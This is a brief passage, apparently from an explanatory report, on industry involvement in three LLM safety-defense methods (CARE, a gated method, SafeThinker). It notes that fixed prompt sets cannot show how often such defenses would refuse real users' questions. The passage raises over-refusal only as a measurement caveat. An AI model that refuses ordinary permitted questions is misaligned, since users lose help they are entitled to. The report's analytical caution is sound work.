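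The CARE paper comes partly from Alibaba's Qwen team, Ant Group employees contributed to the gated method, and Didi employees contributed to SafeThinker. The companies' involvement shows commercial interest but is not evidence that any public chat service uses such a defense. The experiments used fixed sets of prompts, so they cannot show how often a defense would refuse the questions that a service's users ask.
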